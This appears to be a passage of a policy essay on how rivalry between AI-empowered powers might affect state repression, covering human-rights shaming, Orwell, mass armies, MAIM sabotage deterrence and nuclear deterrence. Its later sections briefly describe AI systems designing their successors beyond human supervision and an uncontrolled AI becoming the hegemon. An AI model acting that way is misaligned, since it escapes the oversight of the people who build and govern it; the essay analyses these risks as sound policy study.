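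The rivalry also led Washington to support cruelty elsewhere. In June 1954, a month after *Brown*, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, because American officials thought him too close to communists. The United States then armed and trained the forces of a series of brutal Guatemalan governments. A UN-backed truth commission estimated in 1999 that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's civil war, and it attributed 93% of the abuses it documented to the state and its paramilitary allies. Because Guatemala was formally independent, these abuses were not internal American cruelty, but an account of how the Cold War affected cruel treatment would be badly incomplete if it covered desegregation and omitted them.

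Comparisons across many countries also suggest that armed conflict makes governments harsher. A 1994 study by the political scientists Steven Poe and Neal Tate examined state killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment in 153 countries from 1980 to 1987. Civil war and international war were each associated with substantially more repression, even after accounting for a country's repression in the previous year, wealth, population and level of democracy. In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), which covers 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, Christian Davenport found that electoral participation and competition generally reduced torture and killing, but that conflict could outweigh this effect.

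These studies are an imperfect guide to the Cold War because its two main rivals avoided fighting each other directly. Cruel governments may also provoke some of the wars that seem to make them cruel. Still, a government can justify jailing critics more easily when it fears attack than when it fears only embarrassment. Two AI-empowered blocs that each expected the other to strike first would probably be closer to the first situation.

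### Critics the target believes

The political scientist Rochelle Terman has studied when it helps for one government to criticise how another treats its people, which scholars call shaming. She told UChicago News that criticism from a partner is more credible and puts more at stake for the target, which wants to keep the partnership. A rival's criticism is easy to dismiss as a cynical attack, and leaders can gain support at home by defying it. Governments condemn rivals freely but hesitate to offend friends, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to help.

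Part of the evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states take turns examining one another's human rights records. Reviewers make recommendations, and the state under review must publicly accept or decline each one. Terman and Voeten (2018) analysed more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds and measured the ties between each pair of states by alliances, arms sales, aid and general political closeness. Close partners were gentler reviewers on average, but when they did criticise, the state under review accepted their recommendations more often than substantially identical ones from countries with weaker ties. Comparing nearly identical recommendations helps separate the effect of who is criticising from the effect of what they ask for.

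However, accepting a recommendation is only a promise. Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli studied whether recommendations about sexual violence changed the conduct of states that had committed it in armed conflicts. They found a reduction on some measures and no apparent effect on most. Friendly states may also choose easier subjects to criticise. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) shows that states consider how sensitive an issue is for the target, so partners criticise one another more readily on some violations than on others.

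Terman also ran survey experiments in the United States. Keen (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, a review of Terman's book of the same name, reports that foreign criticism of the United States made American respondents less willing to mobilise for human rights, although they had supported such criticism of other countries. Keen extends Terman's argument to the Cold War and doubts that either side's accusations aimed to reform the other. He thinks the accusations mostly strengthened each side's sense of identity and hardened its opponent's position.

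Southern officials often resisted direct pressure. In 1951 Virginia executed seven Black men for the rape of a white woman, despite protests that communist groups had helped to organise in several countries. The historian Eric Rise concluded that the governor refused clemency to at least some of the men partly because he did not want to seem swayed by radicals.

State Department officials discounted left-wing critics too, but they listened to friendly ones. When Helen Vlachos, a columnist for a conservative Greek newspaper, called American racism the country's Achilles heel in 1948, the embassy in Athens reported that she had no anti-American bias and that most educated Athenians agreed with her. In 1950 a Dutch foreign ministry official told an American diplomat that racial attitudes were the one effective theme in anti-American propaganda, and that even America's friends found them hard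 to explain. Dudziak's case therefore fits Terman's findings better than it first appears to. Soviet writers spread the story and gave undecided countries an alternative to the United States, but American diplomats found complaints hardest to dismiss when they came from people they wanted to keep as friends.

### What AI-empowered blocs would still have to fear

Foreign criticism would have achieved much less if Black Americans had been unable to use it. They had lawyers, independent courts, their own newspapers and votes in closely fought northern states. Both superpowers courted the same undecided countries, and Americans publicised Soviet labour camps as energetically as the Soviet press publicised lynchings. But a Soviet prisoner's family could not sue the government in an independent court or help vote it out. An autocracy that ran on AI would resemble the Soviet Union in this respect.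 Foreign criticism could still influence a democracy with the same technology, as long as its courts and voters controlled the people in charge of the AI.

Outsiders would also need information that third countries believed. *Trud* could quote American newspapers because they had printed the story. A ruler who reads every message could identify a witness before she reached a foreign journalist, and replacing guards with machines would leave fewer people who could confess. Satellites would still photograph a new camp but would reveal little about what happened inside. If fake video were convincing, the ruler could also dismiss genuine footage as his rival's invention. Testimony from a country with no stake in the rivalry would then be especially valuable.

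Such countries might not stay neutral for long. American officials worried about opinion in Lagos and Bombay because Nigeria and India might lean towards Moscow. A self-sufficient bloc would have less use for trade with neutral countries, but it might still want their votes on international rules for AI or a base on their territory, or want to keep its rival from getting either. That last motive doesn't depend on needing foreign goods, so the bloc could still compete for their allegiance as long as its rival remained a threat.

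Dependence on one bloc for AI could silence those countries even while both blocs wanted their support. *Be My Friendly Reviewers* (Lu 2024) studied how Chinese development finance affects the reviews that other countries give China at the UN. Lu used the text of all 90,938 recommendations from three rounds of reviews to score how harshly states treated one another, then compared the reviews of China with records of Chinese projects and debt relief. Countries that received more money generally reviewed China more leniently, but the effect was concentrated among those with some commitment to liberal human rights, though not a strong one. Governments close to China's views were lenient without the money, while those furthest from its views stayed critical even when they took it.

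The middle group resembles the audience that worried Acheson, and money can quiet it. Shared identity with the victims may not prevent this. Newspapers in Asia and Africa took the treatment of Black Americans personally, but Terman notes that many Muslim governments have refused to condemn China's alleged abuse of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, for fear of losing a profitable partnership. Lu's committed critics are a more hopeful sign, though they risked only loans and construction projects. A government whose hospitals, tax office and army ran on one bloc's models would have much more to lose, and some critics who would risk losing a railway might keep quiet to avoid a shutdown.

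A second supplier could restore some of a dependent country's freedom. If the rival bloc offered to replace the missing AI quickly, the country could threaten to change sides, and its opinion would matter again. The threat's credibility would depend on how long the country's hospitals and army could manage during the switch. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, published in November 2026, Vashistha warns that most of the world already has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. A country with no say in the technology can still be worth courting, as many newly independent states were in the 1950s, but only while it is free to choose between the rival powers.

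## Orwell's three superstates: rivals that leave each other alone

If a few powers grew so large that no undecided countries were left to win over, they might lose interest in how the others treated their prisoners. George Orwell described such a world in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper article published in October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Orwell thought the most urgent question about the atomic bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that an age tends to be despotic when its main weapon is expensive, and that ordinary people have a chance when the weapon is cheap. Workshops almost anywhere could produce muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. The later breech-loading rifle was still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks and bombers favoured the state. By Orwell's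 count, five countries could wage a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945. The atomic bomb required an enormous industrial effort, so he expected it to continue the trend.

Orwell thought the bomb's owners would probably agree tacitly never to use it on one another and would threaten only those who could not retaliate. He considered this likelier than the bigger wars many people feared. The bomb might then rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt" while making its owners military equals. Orwell did not explain how a ruler could use an atomic bomb against rioters in his own capital, and it is hard to see how one could. The argument is much stronger when applied to foreign armies, because the bomb can deter them from coming to the rioters' aid.

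### Burnham's map and Orwell's doubts

Orwell took his three superstates from *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), by the American writer James Burnham. Burnham predicted that executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers would replace the capitalists, crush the working class and keep all power for themselves. He expected superstates to form around the industrial centres of Europe, Asia and America. These states would fight over the remaining territory but probably never conquer one another completely.

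In 1945, Orwell wrote that Burnham's geography had turned out to be correct. Seven months later, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, he was much harder on Burnham. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, first beating Britain and only then attacking and beating the Soviet Union. By the winter of 1944–45, he thought the Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that Burnham always predicted more of whatever was happening when he wrote, and attributed this to a worship of power.

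He also thought Burnham had overlooked a weakness of dictatorships: rulers are most likely to make huge mistakes where public opinion has no power. Hitler, for example, attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated and the United States was plainly preparing to fight. Orwell predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society".

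Three years later, he published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a slave society that seems likely to last for ever. Its hero reads a forbidden book that explains how his world works. A Party official later says that he helped write the book, but that its description is true. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, have divided most of the earth. No two of them together could conquer the third, and each finds nearly all the materials it needs at home. They fight constantly, with small forces, over a belt of land with about a fifth of the world's people, and whoever holds a piece of it enslaves the inhabitants. In the 1950s, they dropped hundreds of atomic bombs, but they stopped without any agreement once their rulers saw that a few more would end their own power.

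Hitler's kind of mistake cannot destroy these regimes. In earlier centuries, according to the forbidden book, a ruler could believe what he liked about religion or ethics, but he had to face facts when he designed a gun, because he could lose his country if he lost a war. "While wars could be won or lost, no ruling class could be completely irresponsible." Once nobody can lose, rulers only have to stop people from starving in inconvenient numbers and keep up with their rivals' weapons. A permanent peace would have the same effect as the permanent war if each state was safe inside its own borders.

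No foreign pressure could improve life in Oceania. Its rivals cannot invade it, and it could ignore an embargo. They also have no reason to object to its system, because they govern their own people in nearly the same way, and each regime needs a foreign enemy to justify shortages and obedience. Anyone who escaped across the border would face similar police there.

The Cold War was less bleak, because one superpower was far freer than the other and both had to compete for the favour of governments in between. One of them also collapsed, a possibility Orwell did not foresee, according to Michael Hiltzik's *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). That is true of the article and the novel, but a little unfair to what Orwell wrote in 1946. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. The warheads had kept foreign armies out for four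 decades, but the regime also needed soldiers who would obey. When hardliners seized power in Moscow that August, the troops they counted on to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup failed within three days.

### Several AI powers

Amodei mentions Orwell's novel in reply to people who expect defences to cancel out the new tools of repression, with drones stopping drones and better cyberdefence stopping cyberattacks. He answers that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences, so they depend on a balance of power between the owners of that AI. Because this balance would protect the owners but not the people they rule, he wants to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it could never take over the world. He thinks such autocracy may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology.

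One of his remedies is an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, which would make some mass surveillance and propaganda by powerful AI crimes against humanity. He admits that politics has turned against international norms. The taboo would also be hard to enforce against a state that, like Orwell's superstates, nobody could defeat.

Orwell's question about manufacture has no single answer for AI. Training a leading model is like building a battleship, because very few organisations can afford the data centres. A finished model is more like a smuggled rifle, because copying it costs almost nothing and anyone can download one that is only months behind the best. The state probably still has the advantage. A dissident might use a downloaded model on her laptop to hide her messages or write a leaflet, but a ministry can run a million copies and also owns the cameras and the drones.

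### When is rescue worth the risk?

A toy calculation shows why a power that cannot be invaded safely may do as it likes at home. Suppose a foreign government is deciding whether to send an army to stop a massacre. It intervenes only if

**pV > c + qL**

where

- **p** is the probability that the intervention succeeds
- **V** is the value of success to the foreign government, including whatever weight it gives to the victims
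- **c** is the cost of the intervention itself, in lives and money
- **q** is the probability that the ruler retaliates with nuclear weapons
- **L** is the loss the foreign government suffers if he does.

All the numbers below are invented, and V, c and L are in the same arbitrary units. L is 2,000 in every row after the first.

| Situation | pV | c + qL | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler has no nuclear weapons | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 | Yes |
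| 5% chance of nuclear retaliation | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 + 100 = 120 | No |
| The same risk, but success is certain | 1 × 100 = 100 | 20 + 100 = 120 | No |
| The same risk, but the ruler also threatens the foreign government, so V is 300 | 0.5 × 300 = 150 | 20 + 100 = 120 | Yes |

With these numbers, any chance of retaliation above 1.5% is enough to stop the rescue, so the ruler can deter it without convincing anyone that he would probably use his weapons. At 5%, even a perfect army would stay at home. If he begins to threaten his neighbours, however, they may decide to fight despite the risk. He is safest when he is cruel only to people inside his borders, which fits the record of the regimes that foreign armies have removed.

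The risk also depends on what the outside powers are trying to do. A ruler who expects to be hanged has less to lose by firing his missiles than one who faces only a small protected zone near his frontier. Removing him would therefore help the victims most but would also be most likely to provoke him. If advanced AI could find and disable his missiles first, as Amodei thinks possible, q would fall and the calculation might change.

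Nuclear weapons do not explain every failure to rescue a state's victims. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, yet it did not try to free the prisoners in Soviet labour camps. The Soviet army was enormous, which made c very large, and few Americans would have gone to war again to free them. Federal Union's *The Federal Idea* gives a similar explanation for the failure of the League of Nations in the 1930s. The League's members deplored Japan's seizure of Manchuria and Italy's conquest of Abyssinia but would not risk fighting a great power in a cause that was not their own. If Japan had taken Hong Kong, the British would have fought at once. Those cases were invasions, which usually alarm foreigners more than prison camps do.

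Gentler measures can be worthwhile even when they will probably fail. Suppose that refusing to sell a ruler a machine has only a 5% chance of changing his conduct, that the seller loses 2 by refusing, and that there is no risk of war. Then pV is 5, more than the seller loses, so refusing is worthwhile. Nuclear weapons do little to protect a ruler against a supplier who stops selling, so he would need self-sufficiency as well.

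### Soldiers, taxes and votes

Fear of defeat by rivals can make a ruler govern better, even if those rivals don't care about his victims. *Technological change and the international system* finds that over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. Leaders apparently feared that backwardness would leave them open to attack. The same fear may have helped protect Soviet physics. According to an often-repeated story, officials planned a conference in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois errors, but cancelled it after the head of the bomb project warned that there would be no bomb without those theories. Soviet geneticists, whose work had no such military use, had already lost their posts, and some had died in prison.

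For about two centuries, governments also needed enormous numbers of soldiers. The political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth trace modern democracy to that need in *Forged Through Fire*. According to NYU Law's summary of their history, *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry, which needed few peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder made large infantries necessary, and rulers had to concede some rights to the people who served in them. From the eighteenth century, mass armies required the cooperation of nearly everyone. In Britain, about two in five men could not vote before the First World War. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to almost all of them and to most women over thirty.

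Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites also began to provide public goods and take less for themselves so that people would agree to fight (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). Elites tried to make the population more uniform as well. This could harm the minorities whose service rulers needed, for example when teachers punished children for speaking their own language.

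The best statistical evidence is about taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argued that mass mobilisation led to demands that the rich pay more, to make the burdens of war fairer. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) used two centuries of inheritance taxes to test this against the more obvious explanation, that poor people taxed the rich once they could vote. They compared tax changes in countries that extended the vote or fought a mass war with changes in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mass war raised taxes on the rich, and little evidence that the vote did. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reports a similar finding by Juliana Londoño Vélez for income tax. Wars in which more than 2% of the population served made taxes substantially more progressive, and the change outlasted the wars.

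Comparisons between countries cannot easily show that fairness was the reason, since governments that fought huge wars also had huge debts. To separate the two, Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, compared districts within Britain, which all shared the same national debt but had lost different shares of their men. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers to parliamentary constituencies. In England and Wales, each additional percentage point in a constituency's conscript death rate raised the left's share of the vote by about 0.47 points between 1918 and 1935. MPs from the worst-hit constituencies were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed direct taxation. Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt also mattered.

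Sacrifice didn't always bring these rewards. Dorr and Shin (2020) argue in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Tchaouchev cites research finding that places in Germany with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

High taxes on the rich are also only indirectly relevant to protection against torture, because they show rulers giving something up to people whose help they need. The vote matters more, since electoral participation generally goes with less torture and killing. But a review of *Forged Through Fire* in the Claremont Review of Books notes that Nazi Germany and the communist states raised vast armies through fear, promises and national pride. The death rate in Soviet labour camps peaked in 1942 and 1943, when the army was desperate for men. The government released hundreds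 of thousands of prisoners to fight, while those too weak to be useful starved. Military need saved some of the people the state could use, but it gave a regime that could command obedience by terror little reason to spare the rest.

### When machines fight and work

Governments began to need fewer soldiers long before AI. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made it possible to move and supply armies of millions in the nineteenth century, but precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. Support for taxing the rich also weakened as memories of the world wars faded, according to EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich*.

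Even so, Americans kept the vote after the United States ended conscription in 1973, so people may not lose rights as soon as their rulers stop needing them as soldiers. Courts, parties and habits outlast the wars that helped to create them, and a government without a mass army still needs workers and taxpayers. Ferejohn worries that democracy will atrophy unless ordinary citizens remain essential to some large common effort.

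*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers what happens when a state hardly needs people. It argues that governments serve people mainly because they depend on them, and that elections are only the visible part of this dependence. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law while they were autocracies, which the paper treats as a substantial reason they became democracies two generations later.

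AI could remove the government's dependence on its citizens in several ways at once. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI companies and will depend less on an educated, healthy population. If machines replace police officers and soldiers, the government will no longer have to worry about offending their families. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may struggle to understand the rules they live under. The paper does not assume anyone plans this. Each step might reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services.

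Rivalry would speed up these changes. A government that kept human soldiers and officials on principle might fall behind one that did not, so fear of foreign enemies would push even reluctant leaders to replace them. Military competition once led states to give infantrymen the vote, but in these conditions it would reward rulers for making their people unnecessary.

Oil states offer a partial preview, because their governments live on exports instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, predicts that governments living off AI companies would similarly lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may find it easier to keep them compliant with jobs and subsidies than to starve them. Saudi rulers spend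 much of their oil money on both, though citizens still cannot vote them out and can go to prison for a post on social media.

Norway already had long-established elections and courts when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. Perhaps a country that is well governed when AI arrives can stay that way, which is a reason to strengthen its institutions beforehand. But oil states, Norway included, still need people to staff their armies and foreigners to buy their oil. A self-sufficient AI state would need neither, so we would probably underestimate the danger if we judged it by the oil states.

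### Frightened people give bad information

Repression might still deprive a state's rulers of accurate information, which could cause the state to lose to its rivals. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that surveillance will always make serious mistakes, even with much better AI. Citizens who know they are being monitored will use coded language or leave their phones at home. Local officials will hide unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. An AI trained on the resulting records will give the ruler a precise but false picture of the country.

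They also show that a search for a rare kind of person produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one citizen in ten thousand is a threat to the regime, or 100 people in a population of a million. A system that is right 99% of the time will catch 99 of them, but it will also accuse about 10,000 of the 999,900 who are harmless. So roughly 99 out of every 100 people it flags will be innocent. If the regime demands stronger evidence, it will accuse fewer innocent people but miss more of its real opponents.

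Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because a second test can change it. If another 99% accurate system with unrelated errors checked everyone the first one flagged, about 98 real opponents and 100 innocent people would remain. The two systems' errors might be related, though, since the same coded language could fool both.

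China's Health Code, a phone app that controlled movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, shows how such systems go wrong. It gave people a green, yellow or red status, and sometimes sent them into quarantine without a clear explanation. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against the Covid rules spread across the country that November. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police pursued some of the protesters.

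The government probably gave way partly because the rules were damaging the economy, and an economy that ran without people would not have suffered in the same way. The argument about false alarms has the same problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that false alarms harm a regime by wasting police time and angering innocent people. A ruler with machines to make the arrests and nothing to fear from a strike might accept arresting 10,000 innocent people to catch 99 opponents, in which case bad information would make him more cruel.

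Iran's regime carried on after its surveillance failed. It installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying the code, and the cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people. It still needed men to do the shooting, and it brought in foreign militias to help.

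Rival states would punish a ruler's ignorance of his people only if it created a weakness they could exploit. Hitler's ignorance led to a war he could lose. A ruler with a secure nuclear force can be badly wrong about what his people think and still be safe from invasion, as long as the missiles work.

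## Threats of sabotage and nuclear retaliation: keeping several AI powers in being

Missiles might stop protecting a weaker state if a rival built AI far better than anyone else's. Strategists have suggested two ways that several powers could still survive. If an AI project might make its owner a hegemon, other states could threaten to sabotage it before it succeeds. If that failed, states that had lost the AI race might still use their nuclear weapons to deter the winner from conquering them.

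### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to deter one another from building superintelligence alone, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

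Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that it might overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Those rivals could not trust a promise never to do this. They would therefore treat the state's effort to build a superintelligence as a threat to their survival and try to stop it.

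The main trigger for action is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A lab whose researchers merely use AI to work faster has not reached that point. Recursion could make a small lead compound, as Amodei fears. It could also produce an AI that nobody controls, because people would supervise very little of the work. Even allies of the state pursuing recursion might therefore want to prevent it.

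A rival's response would begin with spying, which intelligence agencies do anyway. If the project continued, the rival could secretly spoil its training runs, then openly attack its computers over the internet, and finally bomb its data centres. Each step would do some damage and warn the government behind the project that worse would follow.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because AI projects are easy to sabotage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is poor, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fortify its projects, but that takes time and money, and it would fall behind in the meantime. A secret dash for superintelligence would therefore not be worth the risk, and rivals might come to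 prefer inspecting one another's data centres. MAIM only has to last for the few years it would take to set up the inspections.

Mutual Assured Destruction relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, so the victim must survive and know whom to punish. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires neither, because repeated sabotage delays a training run whether or not anyone discovers who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

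### What the critics doubt

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, and to arrive in some fields years before others. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold lies.

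The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but nobody outside a lab will notice when its last human researcher becomes unnecessary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursive self-improvement may already be visible, because AI agents do so much of the programming for new AI. If AI does 60% of a lab's research one year and 90% the next, a rival must either attack on ambiguous evidence or keep waiting.

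Outsiders may not know how advanced a rival's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (published by RAND, 2025), is fairly hopeful about counting chips, since few companies make the best ones and large data centres are conspicuous. But he doubts that outward signs alone could show whether the chips are doing civilian or military work. Better algorithms also get more from the same chips, and satellites can't detect those improvements.

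Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would help. Their better argument is that governments will accept inspections only if they fear what would happen without them.

Speed raises a similar difficulty. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from AI, has argued that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could otherwise agree on an earlier red line. An earlier line would leave more time, but fewer governments would be willing to bomb a data centre over something still a long way from superintelligence.

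Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and expects an 80% chance that saboteurs will stop it and destroy equipment worth 10. Going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, while giving up is worth nothing, so it goes ahead. The loss from sabotage would have to exceed 25 to change its mind, so rivals would have to threaten much more than the project.

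Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite sabotage. They argue that sabotage would still slow it down, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions, after which other states could consider "sober next steps". They don't specify those steps, but the next level of escalation after sabotage is an act of war. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that if either side reached superintelligence before being attacked, it could probably prevent the attack.

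MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) But states have good reasons to secure their projects. Brundage notes that the United States and China both want to keep the best models away from terrorists and smaller states, and security that stops thieves will also stop most saboteurs.

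Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Each side then knew it would gain nothing by striking first, because the other could always strike back, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. Governments would watch each other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, and a mistaken report could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

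MAIM is probably an accurate account of how governments would behave at first, since they already spy on one another's technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. Sabotage might delay a would-be hegemon by months, or perhaps by years if the project depended on a few huge data centres. MAIM is much less convincing as a stable arrangement, because the threat is easiest to carry out early, when the danger is hardest to prove.

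### Could the loser of the race still deter the winner?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, count the absence of total war between the United States and the Soviet Union among the great successes of the twentieth century and credit nuclear deterrence with a central role. Strategists use the term "secure second strike" for the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack.

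Amodei has suggested three ways powerful AI might take away a state's nuclear deterrent. It might find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He does not predict that any of these will happen.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that deterrence would survive. Armies once had to defeat an enemy's forces before they could do much harm to its cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a country's size no longer decides whether others can conquer it. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it made possible either an attack that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

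Fearon thinks a disarming first strike and a perfect missile shield are both unlikely. To disarm its rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random or hide them better. One colleague suggested to him that if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could keep them in their own large lakes. A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, and nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Russia's worry about American missile defence has already contributed to its development of a nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean.

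Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has fifty hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all fifty only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Even at 99.9%, there is about a 5% chance that at least one survives. Most leaders would not accept that risk of losing a capital city, though one who expected to rule the world afterwards might.

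By the same arithmetic, small arsenals are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of ten launchers has about a 90% chance of destroying them all. AI might therefore take away a poor dictatorship's nuclear deterrent long before it threatened those of China, Russia or the United States.

The launchers' chances may not be independent, either, because a single flaw in the system that sends launch orders could disable all fifty together. Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and combining encryption with random codes printed on paper. He adds that an attack on communications would disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or overthrow the government. This also weakens Amodei's point about warning satellites. A submarine already at sea doesn't need the warning, though a country that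 planned to launch its missiles before they were hit would be in serious trouble without it.

Fearon says much less about the manipulation of people. He writes that if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and weapons officers, he is not sure what anyone could do, but he regards mind control on that scale as fanciful. Amodei's worry could come true without it, since an attacker might only have to bribe, deceive or frighten a few dozen people well enough to delay a decision by an hour. Human spies have often bribed, deceived or frightened people, and governments can partly protect themselves by requiring several people to approve important steps.

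Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. The objection is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't help a government choose which precaution to take. Fearon has the better case for AI that is very capable but still needs factories, sensors and time, because the large nuclear powers would probably see the danger coming and adapt. He admits that their efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be costly and dangerous.

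### War before anyone wins

Preserving several powers does little good if they destroy one another. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described three dangers of a race to superintelligence. A country that starts the race may lose it, the race may cause a war, or the winner may lose control of its AI. In the last case the AI could become the hegemon, and foreign governments would be as helpless against it as the people who built it.

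They give several reasons to expect war and several to doubt it. Governments can count missiles, but nobody can measure AI well, so two countries could each believe it would win a fight. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its weapons. Faster warfare could also tempt a state that was losing ground to let AI decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate.

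Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the prospect of permanent subjection would be more frightening. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and China claims the island while the United States might defend it.

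The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large American lead would make the world safer, since the United States could use part of it to make AI controllable and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would wait quietly meanwhile. They also see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If it isn't, an American rush to get there first could turn China into the competitor that Americans fear.

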